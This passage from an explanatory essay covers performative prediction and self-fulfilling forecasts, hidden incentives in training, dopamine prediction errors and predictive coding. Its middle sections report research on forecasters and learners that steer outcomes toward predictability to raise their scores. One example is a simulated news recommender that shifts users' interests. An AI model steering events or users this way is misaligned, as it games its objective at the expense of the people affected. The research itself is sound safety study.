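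Σ_a p_a C ∇ ln p_a = C Σ_a ∇p_a = 0

The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. A worse guess now cannot make the rest of a court transcript easier to predict, because the transcript already exists. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, similarly argues that next-token prediction is not a goal, because it does not influence the tokens.

When a model writes its own answer during post-training, an early token can receive credit for its effect on later ones. Each token the model picks becomes part of the context for the next, so an early choice can change which later tokens are likely. In the parity task, starting on a long answer makes a correct final token more likely, so reinforcement learning can strengthen that first choice.

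### Preparing for later tokens

Although a network's predictions cannot change the training text, its computation at one position can still help it predict later tokens. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute lists of numbers called hidden states at each position and can use them at later positions. The loss on a later token therefore depends partly on earlier computation, which gradient descent also adjusts.

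Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways that computation at one position can help with later predictions. In pre-caching, the network computes something that is useless for the present prediction but helps with a later one. With breadcrumbs, whatever is most useful for the present prediction is also useful later. To tell these apart, they used myopic training, which blocks gradients from the loss on a later token to computation at earlier positions. A network trained this way still has breadcrumbs, but it is under no pressure to pre-cache.

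They first built an artificial task in which preparation helps. At each position the network received a random number, x, and a random switch determined whether it had to output x itself or a sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers. Computing sin(10x) as soon as x arrives does not help with the output at that position, but it leaves less to compute later. Ordinary networks learned to compute it early, and their scaled loss was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the sum was needed. Myopic networks had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the loss from always answering zero.

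The difference was much smaller for ordinary language. A 124-million-weight network with the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a loss per token of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could use only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier text remained without any pressure to pre-cache. In a second family of models, with up to 2.8 billion weights, the difference grew with size, so these results may understate pre-caching in today's much larger models.

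Later work supports both parts of this picture. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that the planning horizon depends on the task. When a network produced strings from an artificial grammar, its computation before each output carried information mainly about the next few tokens, but in path-finding problems it also carried a good deal about more distant ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) finds that in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, the features that owed most to pre-caching contributed less to predicting distant tokens than did features that directly served the next token. This result favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

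Pre-caching helps a network predict later text, but it doesn't influence what that text is, even if the preparation is deliberate. A pianist who reads ahead in the score similarly gets her hands ready for the next bar without changing the notes.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

C cancels only if a guess has no effect on later events, but a published forecast can affect them. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, gives the example of a central bank that predicts a recession. A factory owner may then decide not to build, even if she knows about self-fulfilling prophecies, because she expects other people to believe the prediction. Fewer factories make a recession more likely. The same reasoning can lead depositors to start a run on a bank.

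Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If the forecast is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and a run has a probability of 0.1. If it is 0.5 or higher, they hurry to withdraw their money and the probability is 0.95. Two forecasts are self-confirming, which means that each equals the probability it brings about. Their expected log losses are

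forecast of 0.1: −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.325 nats

forecast of 0.95: −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.199 nats

Both forecasts state the probability correctly. The second has the lower loss only because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. The loss does not depend on the harm a run causes. If panic raised the probability of a run only to 0.85, the self-confirming forecast of 0.85 would have a loss of 0.42 nats, and the calm forecast would have the lower loss.

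Training on past data does not compare these two losses, so the forecast it settles on depends on the starting point. If past forecasts were low, runs occur in 10% of the records, and training moves the forecast to 0.1. Depositors stay calm, so new records look like the old ones. If past forecasts were high, the same process settles at 0.95. An optimiser that accounts for the forecast's effects would compare the loss of 0.325 at 0.1 with the loss of 0.199 at 0.95 and publish 0.95, causing the run.

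The difference is visible in the slope of the loss. Let f be the forecast and q(f) the probability of a run that it produces. Then

slope of the loss = (slope with q held fixed) + q′(f) × ln[(1 − f)/f]

where q′(f) is the rate at which the probability of a run changes with the forecast. Training on records uses only the first term. The second term gives credit for influence. In the newspaper example it is zero everywhere except at the jump at 0.5, so small steps from 0.1 would never discover the lower loss at 0.95. The optimiser would have to try a high forecast or know how depositors behave. If depositors responded gradually, even a small step could exploit their response.

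### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

Perdomo and colleagues formalize this distinction with two definitions. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that result from using it. A performatively stable model has the lowest expected loss of any model on the data that result from its own use, with those data held fixed, so retraining on them would leave it unchanged.

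"Performative Prediction" gives the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.7 plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. A first forecast of 0.5 produces heads 70% of the time, so retraining gives 0.7. That raises the frequency of heads to 72%, and further retraining gives 0.72 and then 0.722, where the forecast settles. With squared error as the loss, this stable forecast is not the optimal one, which is 0.75. The optimal forecast overstates the probability of heads, which is then 0.725, but it makes the coin more predictable, so the expected loss is 0.2000 instead of the stable forecast's 0.2006.

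In this case the two forecasts are close. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data change little enough in response to the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close to each other. Without these conditions they can be far apart, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in general neither property implies the other.

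Sometimes no forecast is stable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the model forecasts 90%, these patients get extra care and 20% of them die. Retraining on these records lowers the forecast, so the extra care stops and the death rate returns to 90%. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is exactly 70%. Since that is not above the threshold, the patients don't get the extra care, which would have saved most of them.

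*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops methods for lowering performative risk directly, because stable models can have a much higher loss. Whether this is desirable depends on the loss. In the hospital example, a successful method would lower the forecaster's error but leave the patients worse off.

### Honest forecasts and the best score

Economists and statisticians have long studied how to reward a forecaster for honesty. A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. It is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score only by reporting the probabilities she believes. The log score, ln p, is strictly proper, which is why 70/30 was the best prediction for the two tokens, but the plain reward for a correct guess is not. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points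 out that most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that can influence the outcomes they predict. They treat the forecast as an action and the score as its reward. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one forecast is self-confirming but another has a higher expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming, excluding forecasts that give an outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

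Their bank run example shows why. Depositors respond gradually, and the self-confirming forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. With their formula for the response, the log score is highest at a forecast of about 0.97, which makes the probability of a run about 0.94. The forecaster exaggerates for the same reason as with the coin. In the newspaper example, 0.95 was both self-confirming and optimal only because depositors ignored small changes in the forecast.

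The size of this error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the world. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. For questions with two outcomes, a special scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, but it needs extremely uneven stakes. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes another class of rules for yes-or-no questions, in a model that also allows audits of the forecaster.

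A simpler remedy is to change the training procedure. Oesterheld and colleagues consider procedures that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while improving the forecast, then observe the new probabilities and repeat. Under suitable conditions, repeated retraining and repeated gradient descent lead to self-confirming forecasts. These procedures do not favor the most predictable outcome, which would give the lowest loss, so the starting point and other incidental factors determine whether the newspaper's forecast ends at 0.1 or 0.95.

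### Experiments on hidden incentives

The AI researcher Abram Demski illustrated this problem in a parable about a forecasting machine called the Predict-O-Matic. The characters disagree about whether the machine would learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. One argument is that it would, because such prophecies would lower its error. The opposing argument is that training only adjusts its predictions toward what happened, without crediting it for making events easier to predict. Both arguments can be correct because they describe different training procedures.

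Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which procedures lead a learner to exploit its influence on its future data. They call an incentive hidden if the learner could do better by influencing that data but does not learn to, and revealed if it does so more often than chance. They made the tasks very simple so that a failure to exploit the influence would be unlikely to come from a lack of ability.

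In the first task, a predictor had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero. The best guess for both was zero, but guessing above 0.5 for the second number would make the first perfectly predictable at the next step. The predictor could therefore accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later.

In the second task, the learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Cooperating lowered the learner's immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward in the next round by a full point. It would therefore get 0 points per round if it always cooperated and −0.5 if it always defected. The researchers trained the learner to maximise only the present reward, so they expected it to defect.

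| Training procedure | Did it reveal the incentive? |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the present loss or reward | Almost never |
| Gradient descent with population-based training added | Often, especially with many learners and frequent selection |
| Gradient descent with an outer reinforcement learner added | Yes, when the outer learner added up rewards over more than one step |
| Q-learning on the present reward, with no outer procedure | In three of five runs |

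Population-based training runs many learners at once. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still updates only on its current loss, but learners whose earlier actions improved their current data are more likely to survive. Selection can therefore favour learners that influence their future data, even though no individual update favours this.

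A one-step horizon is not a complete safeguard either, as Q-learning shows. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action. A learner that usually cooperates mostly does so after having just cooperated, which gives 0, while during a period of defection it mostly defects after having just defected, which gives −0.5. Its estimates can then be about as high for cooperating as for defecting, although defecting always gives the higher immediate reward. In the runs that revealed the incentive, the learner continued to cooperate 80 to 90% of the time.

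Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. A network predicted which type of article each user would click on and chose the top article. Seeing a topic increased users' interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return, so some drift was inevitable. With population-based training, the network became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster.

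The researchers tried to fix this by moving each learner between separate copies of the environment, so that another learner would inherit the benefits of its influence. This largely restored the intended behaviour in the two simple tasks, although with ten learners and selection at every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work well in the news simulation. These results all come from toy environments, so they identify mechanisms but do not show how often those mechanisms operate in commercial systems.

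### How influence can enter training

Hudson lists four ways in which a forecaster could come to exploit its influence on events even if its developers never include that influence in the gradient. The model may search over possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score, either because its developers built it to or because it learned to. Selection among models, including economic competition, may work like population-based training. A model trained only on historical data may generalise badly when its forecasts start to affect events. Developers might also build powerful models without gradient updates.

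Ordinary reinforcement learning could include a forecast's influence on its outcome more directly. If developers published each forecast that a model sampled and then used the log score as the reward, the reward would include the effects of publication. In the newspaper example, forecasts of 0.95 would score −0.199 on average and forecasts of 0.1 would score −0.325, so the updates would make the high forecast more likely. If the developers instead used questions about events that had already happened, the same log score would no longer reward causing a run, because no forecast could affect its own outcome.

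Hudson tested what happens when training does account for the influence of predictions. In his simulation, a network predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a decision-maker used those predictions to choose among them. The training gradient included the predictions' effect on the choice. Predictions for the chosen actions became more accurate, partly because the choice shifted toward actions with predictable results. Accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's payoff levelled off early.

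Hudson removed a forecaster's incentive to steer decisions toward predictable actions by making two forecasters compete. He scored each by its own accuracy minus the other's. If a more predictable action makes both equally more accurate, neither score changes, so neither forecaster gains by steering the choice. In networks that had already learned to steer, blocking the gradient through the decision-maker's choice reduced the steering, but competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network reduced it faster and further.

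## Recordings and interventions: error signals in animal brains

When an artificial network trains, a program computes its error, and engineers can read it at any time. In an animal, researchers have to look for an error signal in the firing of neurons, then switch those neurons on or off to find out what the signal does. They have done this most thoroughly with dopamine, a chemical that small groups of cells in the midbrain release in many other brain areas. These cells' firing often closely tracks a reward prediction error. Neurons in the cerebral cortex also respond to unexpected sights and sounds, but there is less direct evidence that the cortex learns from these responses.

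### How the error moves from the juice to the light

An animal that checked its predictions only at the end of a trial would have to remember everything that led up to the result. Temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, avoids the wait by comparing successive predictions. If the predictions are right, the value at one moment equals the reward at that moment plus the value at the next, slightly discounted because later rewards count for less. Any discrepancy is an error that the learner can correct at once. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, write it as

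δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward, V(t) is the old estimate of value, V(t+1) is the new one, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Learning moves the old estimate by a fraction of δ.

Suppose a light comes on and a monkey then gets a drop of juice worth 1. The discount factor is 0.9. The trial ends with the juice, so the value afterwards is 0. The monkey cannot tell when the light will come on, so the value just before the light also stays at 0. Only the value of the light changes with experience.

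| Stage | Value of the light | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| After learning | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, but no juice comes | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

If each trial corrects a tenth of the error, the value of the light rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19 and 0.271, and approaches 1. The juice is just as rewarding at the end, but it no longer causes an error because the light already predicts it.

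The rule also explains blocking, an effect Leon Kamin first demonstrated in rats. If a light already predicts food and the experimenter adds a sound, the rat learns little or nothing about the sound, however often food follows it. The model predicts food by adding the values of the two cues. The light contributes 1 and the sound 0, so the food produces no error and neither value changes.

In a real trial the juice may come a second or more after the light, and the animal needs a prediction for every moment in between. In their model, Schultz and colleagues give the light a separate weight for each delay. They chose this method because it works, and they note that experiments had shown almost nothing about how the brain represents a past event over such intervals.

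### Recordings from monkeys and rats

In the experiments that Schultz and colleagues review, monkeys learned to touch a lever for juice when a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate fell well below normal when the juice should have come. That was more than a second after the light, with no other event in between, so the drop must depend on some internal estimate of time. These results correspond to the errors of 1, 0.9, 0 and −1 in the table.

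Each of these responses appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons. The neurons responded similarly to apple and juice, but a puff of air on the hand or salt water in the mouth did not produce the bursts. New stimuli also produced bursts, usually for only the first few presentations. So even the classic recordings contain responses to events that had never brought the animal a reward.

Later work confirmed the main pattern many times, and *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* cites more than twenty monkey studies that support it. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, the size of the response varies with that of the error, and when a reward comes late, the neurons pause at the time it was expected and fire a burst when it arrives. Negative errors are harder to measure, because a neuron that fires five times a second at rest can speed up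 a great deal but can slow down by at most five spikes a second. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multi-step task in which the responses of monkey neurons matched the difference between the sum of several future rewards and the earlier prediction of that sum.

In the healthy rats of *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024), dopamine neurons as a population shifted their firing in the direction that the theory predicts, but most individual neurons did not change significantly. Of 44 neurons, 13 changed their firing significantly when a reward was better than expected, and 7 did so when an expected reward failed to come.

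### Adding an artificial error

A signal that matches the error could still be a by-product of learning, or of excitement about the juice. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this by triggering dopamine bursts when the neurons would not normally respond. They used blocking because animals in that situation receive a reward but do not learn from it.

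Their rats first learned, over 14 or 15 sessions, that they could get sugar water during a certain sound by putting their heads into a port. For four more days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound. The rats already expected the sugar by then, so they should have learned little about the lamp. But the researchers had used a virus to make dopamine neurons in some of the rats sensitive to light, and they used a laser to activate these neurons for one second whenever sugar arrived. A day later, they presented the lamp alone, without sugar or laser.

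On the first presentation, the rats that had received dopamine stimulation with the sugar spent more time in the port than two control groups. One control group had received the stimulation between trials, and the other had received the same laser light but lacked the gene that makes the method work. The effect was modest, and when averaged over all three presentations, the difference between the groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

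Steinberg and colleagues also tested the opposite error. If a pause in dopamine teaches an animal that a reward has gone, filling the pause should slow that learning. They replaced the sugar with plain water, and in a later experiment with nothing, and stimulated the neurons whenever sugar would have come. The stimulated rats kept visiting the port much more than the controls, and part of the difference remained the next day, without any stimulation. The stimulated rats' visits still declined, perhaps because the artificial burst did not fully cancel the natural pause. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) report in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that other researchers have briefly silenced dopamine neurons and found that this mimics a negative error.

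The stimulation apparently changed what the rats learned about the events leading up to the sugar, without making the sugar itself more attractive. Steinberg and colleagues gave rats two flavours of sugar water that they liked equally and stimulated the dopamine neurons only while the rats drank one of them. Afterwards the rats did not prefer that flavour. If the stimulation had made the sugar more attractive, it would have produced a reward prediction error, but the dopamine would not itself have been the error.

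*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) describes a monkey experiment that is also compatible with the theory, though its result seems at first to conflict with that of the rat experiment. The monkey saw one picture before juice and another before the same juice with added dopamine stimulation, and within 20 to 25 repetitions it preferred the picture that led to the stimulation. Under the temporal difference rule, an error changes the value of what preceded it, and the monkey was choosing between cues that came before the stimulation, while the rats were choosing between drinks that had come with it.

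### Errors about more than reward

Animals also learn which neutral events go together. In a procedure called sensory preconditioning, a rat hears a tone and then sees a light, without any reward. Next it learns that the light means food. If the experimenter then plays the tone, the rat looks for food, although the tone has never come before food. It must have learned the link between tone and light in the first stage. The temporal difference formula gives no error in that stage, because every term in it is zero.

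Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine during this procedure in two parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine. In both parts, dopamine release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues during the first stage and errors in predicting reward during the second. This evidence is correlational, but Sharpe and colleagues (2017) had already intervened and found that brief bursts of dopamine were both necessary and sufficient for rats to learn links of this kind.

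*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) tests the traditional view that a dopamine burst adds value to whatever came before it. In three experiments, rats received dopamine stimulation while they learned to associate cues, with and without reward. The cues gained no value of their own, but became linked to the particular events that followed them, whether rewards or neutral cues. Steinberg's rats may therefore have learned that the lamp predicts sugar without coming to value the lamp. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes the content of the dopamine signal as much debated.

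Takahashi and colleagues reported in 2017 that dopamine neurons can also respond when a reward changes in kind but not in value. If a rat likes two flavours of milk equally and gets the one it did not expect, its reward prediction error is zero, but its sensory prediction error is not. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the pattern of activity across a group of dopamine neurons carries information about what changed, whereas a uniform burst would indicate only that something had changed.

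Another kind of prediction error concerns the animal's own actions. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied mice that chose between two responses according to a sound. Dopamine at the back end of the striatum tracked how unexpected the mouse's action was, regardless of the value of the result. A simple version of this error is 1 minus the probability of the action the animal took. If a mouse turns left after a certain tone 60% of the time and turns left now, the error is 0.4, and correcting a tenth of it raises the probability to 64%. The rule strengthens any action the mouse repeats, useful or not, so it cannot find good actions by itself. Once reward errors have made a good action common, the rule can turn it into a stable habit.

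Dopamine neurons vary, so they can carry more than one kind of signal. Dudhabhate and Costa conclude that reward prediction errors are clearest in the neurons that run from one part of the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower striatum. Neurons that connect to other regions have different genetic profiles and often different patterns of activity, some of which follow movement. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) adds that some of what researchers took for a learning signal may regulate ongoing behaviour.

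### An account based on causes

A more radical proposal is that even the classic pattern comes from a different computation. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that animals start from a reward and look back for its cause. Suppose that in one hour a light comes on 20 times and juice arrives 10 times, and that 9 of the 10 drops came just after the light. Looking back, the light preceded 90% of the drops. Looking forward, juice followed the light only 9 times in 20, or 45% of the time. An animal that knows the first figure can work out the second by multiplying it by the relative frequency of the two events:

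0.9 × 10/20 = 0.45

In this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. It responds more to surprising rewards than to expected ones because the cause of an expected reward is already known. Jeong and colleagues devised eight tests for which this account and temporal difference learning make different predictions about dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. They report that the results in every animal fitted the causal account and conflicted with temporal difference learning.

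Supporters of temporal difference learning can reply that such tests rule out only one version of it. The errors that the formula gives depend on which situations the animal tells apart. One monkey might treat the wait for juice as a single long situation, while another treats every half second as a new one. The brain might also keep several value estimates at once. Dudhabhate and Costa say several groups have proposed this to explain other findings that fit the theory poorly.

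A similar adjustment accounted for an earlier anomaly. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects. With a discount factor of 0.9, correct values over the last three steps would be 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the prediction errors would be zero (0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 and 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0). But if the brain represents closeness to the goal in a way that makes value rise more steeply, such as 0.66, 0.81 and 1, the prediction errors grow from about 0.07 to 0.09, consistent with the steady climb in dopamine.

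Such repairs are legitimate, but a theory is hard to refute if researchers can choose its list of situations after each experiment. The repairs are more convincing when they also predict a result not yet observed. Dudhabhate and Costa think that some changes can accommodate much of the evidence, but they doubt that any value-based account can explain learning without reward. They list causal inference among the alternatives, along with the idea that dopamine signals prediction errors about many features besides value. They expect researchers either to improve the temporal difference theory significantly or to abandon it.

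### Predictive coding in the cortex

Sensory errors are central to the predictive coding theory of perception. In Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's 1999 version, each level of the visual system predicts the activity of the level below. Downward connections carry these predictions, and upward connections carry the difference between the actual and predicted activity.

The network uses this error on two timescales. Within a fraction of a second, it changes its activity to fit the input better, which amounts to revising its guess about what is there. More slowly, it changes the strength of its connections so that the first guess will be better next time. Suppose that a listener expects a pianist to strike a key with a force of 1, and that each unit of force should produce 2 units of loudness. She expects a loudness of 2, but the note has a loudness of 4. Her brain has to find an estimate of the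 force, f, that fits both the sound and the expectation, so it minimises

(4 − 2f)² + (f − 1)²

This sum is 4 at the expected force of 1 and reaches its lowest value, 0.8, at a force of 1.8. She now perceives a harder stroke than she expected, and no connection in her brain has had to change. Errors of 0.4 in the loudness and 0.8 in the force remain. Learning from them would slightly raise the force she expects next time and the loudness she expects from a given force.

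Some neuroscientists think that the brain lets its activity settle first and then adjusts its connections to match, an order they call prospective configuration. In an ordinary artificial network, the weights change first, and the activity changes as a result the next time the network receives the same input. In simulations, networks that used prospective configuration disturbed their existing knowledge less when they learned something new, and they learned faster when they updated their weights after each example, as an animal probably has to. These results show that the method has advantages, but not that the cortex uses it.

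Rao and Ballard's main evidence was that their model reproduced a property of the visual cortex. Some cells there respond strongly to a short line but more weakly to a longer one that extends beyond the small area they respond to. After training on natural scenes, the model's error units did the same. Lines in natural scenes usually continue, so the model can predict a long line well from the surroundings, which leaves little error.

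Experimenters have since looked for responses to mismatched input. In one kind of test, a mouse runs on a treadmill while a screen shows a corridor moving past at the same speed. When the experimenter freezes the picture and the mouse keeps running, some neurons in the upper layers of its visual cortex fire strongly. A frozen corridor is normal when the mouse is standing still, so the response seems to depend on comparing what the mouse sees with the movement that running should produce.

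Simpler tests repeat one stimulus several times and then present a different one. A strong response to the odd stimulus is ambiguous, because the cells that respond to the repeated one may just be fatigued. The local-global task avoids this ambiguity. In some blocks of trials, the usual sequence is three identical pictures followed by a different one, so a fourth identical picture is unexpected. Fatigue cannot explain a special response to that picture. Bellet and colleagues (2024) recorded from the prefrontal cortex of macaques during this task and found that neural activity carried information about both the odd picture within a sequence and whether the whole sequence was unusual for its block. The cortex therefore tracks expectations that span several trials, though information about a surprise is not necessarily an error signal that drives learning.

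Other evidence limits the theory. In classical predictive coding, feedback from higher areas should suppress activity that they predict correctly, but in many experiments it strengthens the response to a stimulus that the animal attends to or needs. When each level of a predictive coding network separately minimises its own error in reconstructing the level below, its representations also tend to stay close to the raw input and are of little use for recognising objects. PredNet, a video network based on predictive coding, performed best when trained to reduce only the error in the pixels, and worse when trained to reduce the errors at every level.

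### Recurrent predictive learning

Recurrent predictive learning (RPL), a model of cortical circuits from 2026, keeps the prediction errors but does not try to reconstruct the input. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, like V-JEPA 2, but it works through a video moment by moment and does not need to hide parts of it. An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, z. An integrator combines these lists over time into a running memory, c. A predictor, P, then uses the memory to predict what the encoder will produce a moment later:

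error at time t = difference between P(c_t) and z_(t+Δ)

Here Δ is the time to the predicted moment. As in V-JEPA 2, the training program computes no slopes for the target. This and the separate predictor prevent collapse.

The developers trained RPL on about 5.7 hours of artificial video in which one of eight cartoon animals moved around a square arena. A linear formula could then recover the animal's identity, position, velocity and orientation from the network's memory, with results close to those of a network trained on the correct answers. The developers also trained the same network with a symmetric objective, which encourages it to represent only what stays constant over time. This version could still identify the animal but represented velocity and orientation poorly. After watching eight frames, RPL could also run for 16 steps on its own predictions. The simulated path stayed close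 to the real one, though the error slowly grew.

To compare the model with a brain, the developers trained it on the same picture sequences that Bellet and colleagues had shown to the macaques. Its representations carried information about the order of the pictures, the usual sequence and both kinds of surprise, broadly as the recordings did. Unlike the model, the neurons represented the first and last pictures more distinctly than the middle ones.

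In a hierarchical version, six such circuits each learned from their own error, and together they did about as well as a single deep network. Only representations passed from one circuit to the next, whereas in Rao and Ballard's theory the errors travel upward. The model also predicts that briefly interrupting the connection between encoder and integrator should disturb mainly the integrator, while a lasting interruption should prevent the circuit from learning good representations at all. Nobody has yet identified which cells in the cortex would play these parts. The model has no connections from higher to lower areas, which are plentiful in the cortex. Each circuit still learns by backpropagation, which works slopes back through the layers and which most neuroscientists consider biologically implausible.

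### Counterparts in artificial networks

The classic dopamine signal resembles the error in a value estimate, which a reinforcement learner can also use to judge its last action. Next-token training has no counterpart to this signal because it uses neither rewards nor value estimates. Its loss is never negative, and a high loss does not mean the text was bad.

Mismatch responses in the cortex resemble the errors used to compute a self-supervised loss. The sensory input supplies the target, and the error can have many components, one for each feature that the network predicts. The dopamine signal, at least in the classic account, is a single number that reaches many cells at once. Schultz and colleagues point out that a learner with only such a number may learn the wrong behavior, such as approaching food when it is thirsty. Steven Byrnes draws a related distinction between a learning subsystem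 that includes the cortex and a steering subsystem that supplies rewards.

The newer dopamine findings blur this contrast. Errors about neutral cues or the flavour of milk are sensory prediction errors, so some dopamine signals are closer to a self-supervised loss than to an error about value. The action signal that Greenstreet and colleagues reported is even closer to next-token prediction. The slope for the token that occurs is its probability minus 1, which matches the action error with its sign reversed. Unlike a base model, which learns from text that people wrote, the mouse produces its own targets through its actions.

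### Evidence about motives

*Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) reports that mice press levers to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, and that some continue even when each press also brings an electric shock to the feet. A teaching signal would produce the same behavior, so the result doesn't show that the mice want the error signal itself. If stimulation acts as a positive error after every press, it raises the value of pressing every time. With a forced error of 1, and a tenth of the error added to the value after each press, the value rises from 0 to 10 after 100 presses. With real juice worth 1, the value would level off at 1, because the error would shrink as the prediction improved. Some researchers explain drug addiction in terms of errors that never shrink, although this explanation is controversial.

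Continued pressing despite a shock shows how strong the behaviour is, but not what it is for. Experimenters could test for a goal as they do with food, by delivering the stimulation whether or not the mouse presses.

The pursuit of predictable rewards is evidence against a general desire for positive reward errors. After training, the juice no longer produced a dopamine burst, but the monkeys still reached for the lever to get it. Because the juice was fully predictable, a desire for positive errors would poorly explain why they kept reaching.

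Dopamine may nevertheless affect motivation as well as learning. Schultz and colleagues suggest that the signal could influence choices directly, and they describe a model of a foraging bee that keeps its course while the prediction error is positive and otherwise picks a new one at random. Steinberg and colleagues discuss the possibility that dopamine makes a cue attractive in its own right. They cite an experiment in which animals needed dopamine to acquire this attraction, but not to learn what the cue predicted. Dopamine neurons also respond to cues that predict only information, which is relevant to curiosity. In each case, dopamine may help make an animal pursue a reward, a cue or information, but this does not require the animal to want larger or smaller prediction errors.

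The cortical recordings reveal even less about motives, because most of these experiments give the animal no way to remove the mismatch. A mouse whose corridor freezes might be indifferent, curious or uncomfortable, and its visual cortex could respond the same way in all three cases. To find out, an experimenter would have to give the mouse a lever that set the corridor moving again, and switch the controls as in the listener's button test. A mouse that passed might still only prefer moving scenery, so the experimenter would also have to offer it movement that did not match its running.

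## Brain imaging: how far human brains resemble predictive models

Researchers can rarely put electrodes into a human brain or switch its neurons on and off, so most work on people relies on measurements from outside the skull. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which locate brain activity to within a few millimetres but lag several seconds behind it. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) pick up the electric and magnetic fields of large groups of neurons, with precise timing but only a rough location. Such recordings match the internal activity of language models well enough that some researchers have concluded that brains and models share an objective, predicting the next word, although a match of this kind can have other causes.

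### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

In a typical experiment, a person in a scanner listens to a story and a language model processes a transcript of it. The researchers then look for a formula that turns the hidden states in one of the model's layers into the response of one voxel, a small cube of brain tissue:

predicted response = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + cₙhₙ

Here the h's are the numbers in one layer, 768 of them in the smallest version of GPT-2, and the c's are coefficients that the researchers fit separately for each voxel. The language model does not change. This formula is called an encoding model, and its score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to a story not used in the fitting. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, fitted encoding models to the brain responses of five people who each listened to about five hours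 of podcasts. To allow for the lag in blood oxygen, they used the language model's numbers from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier.

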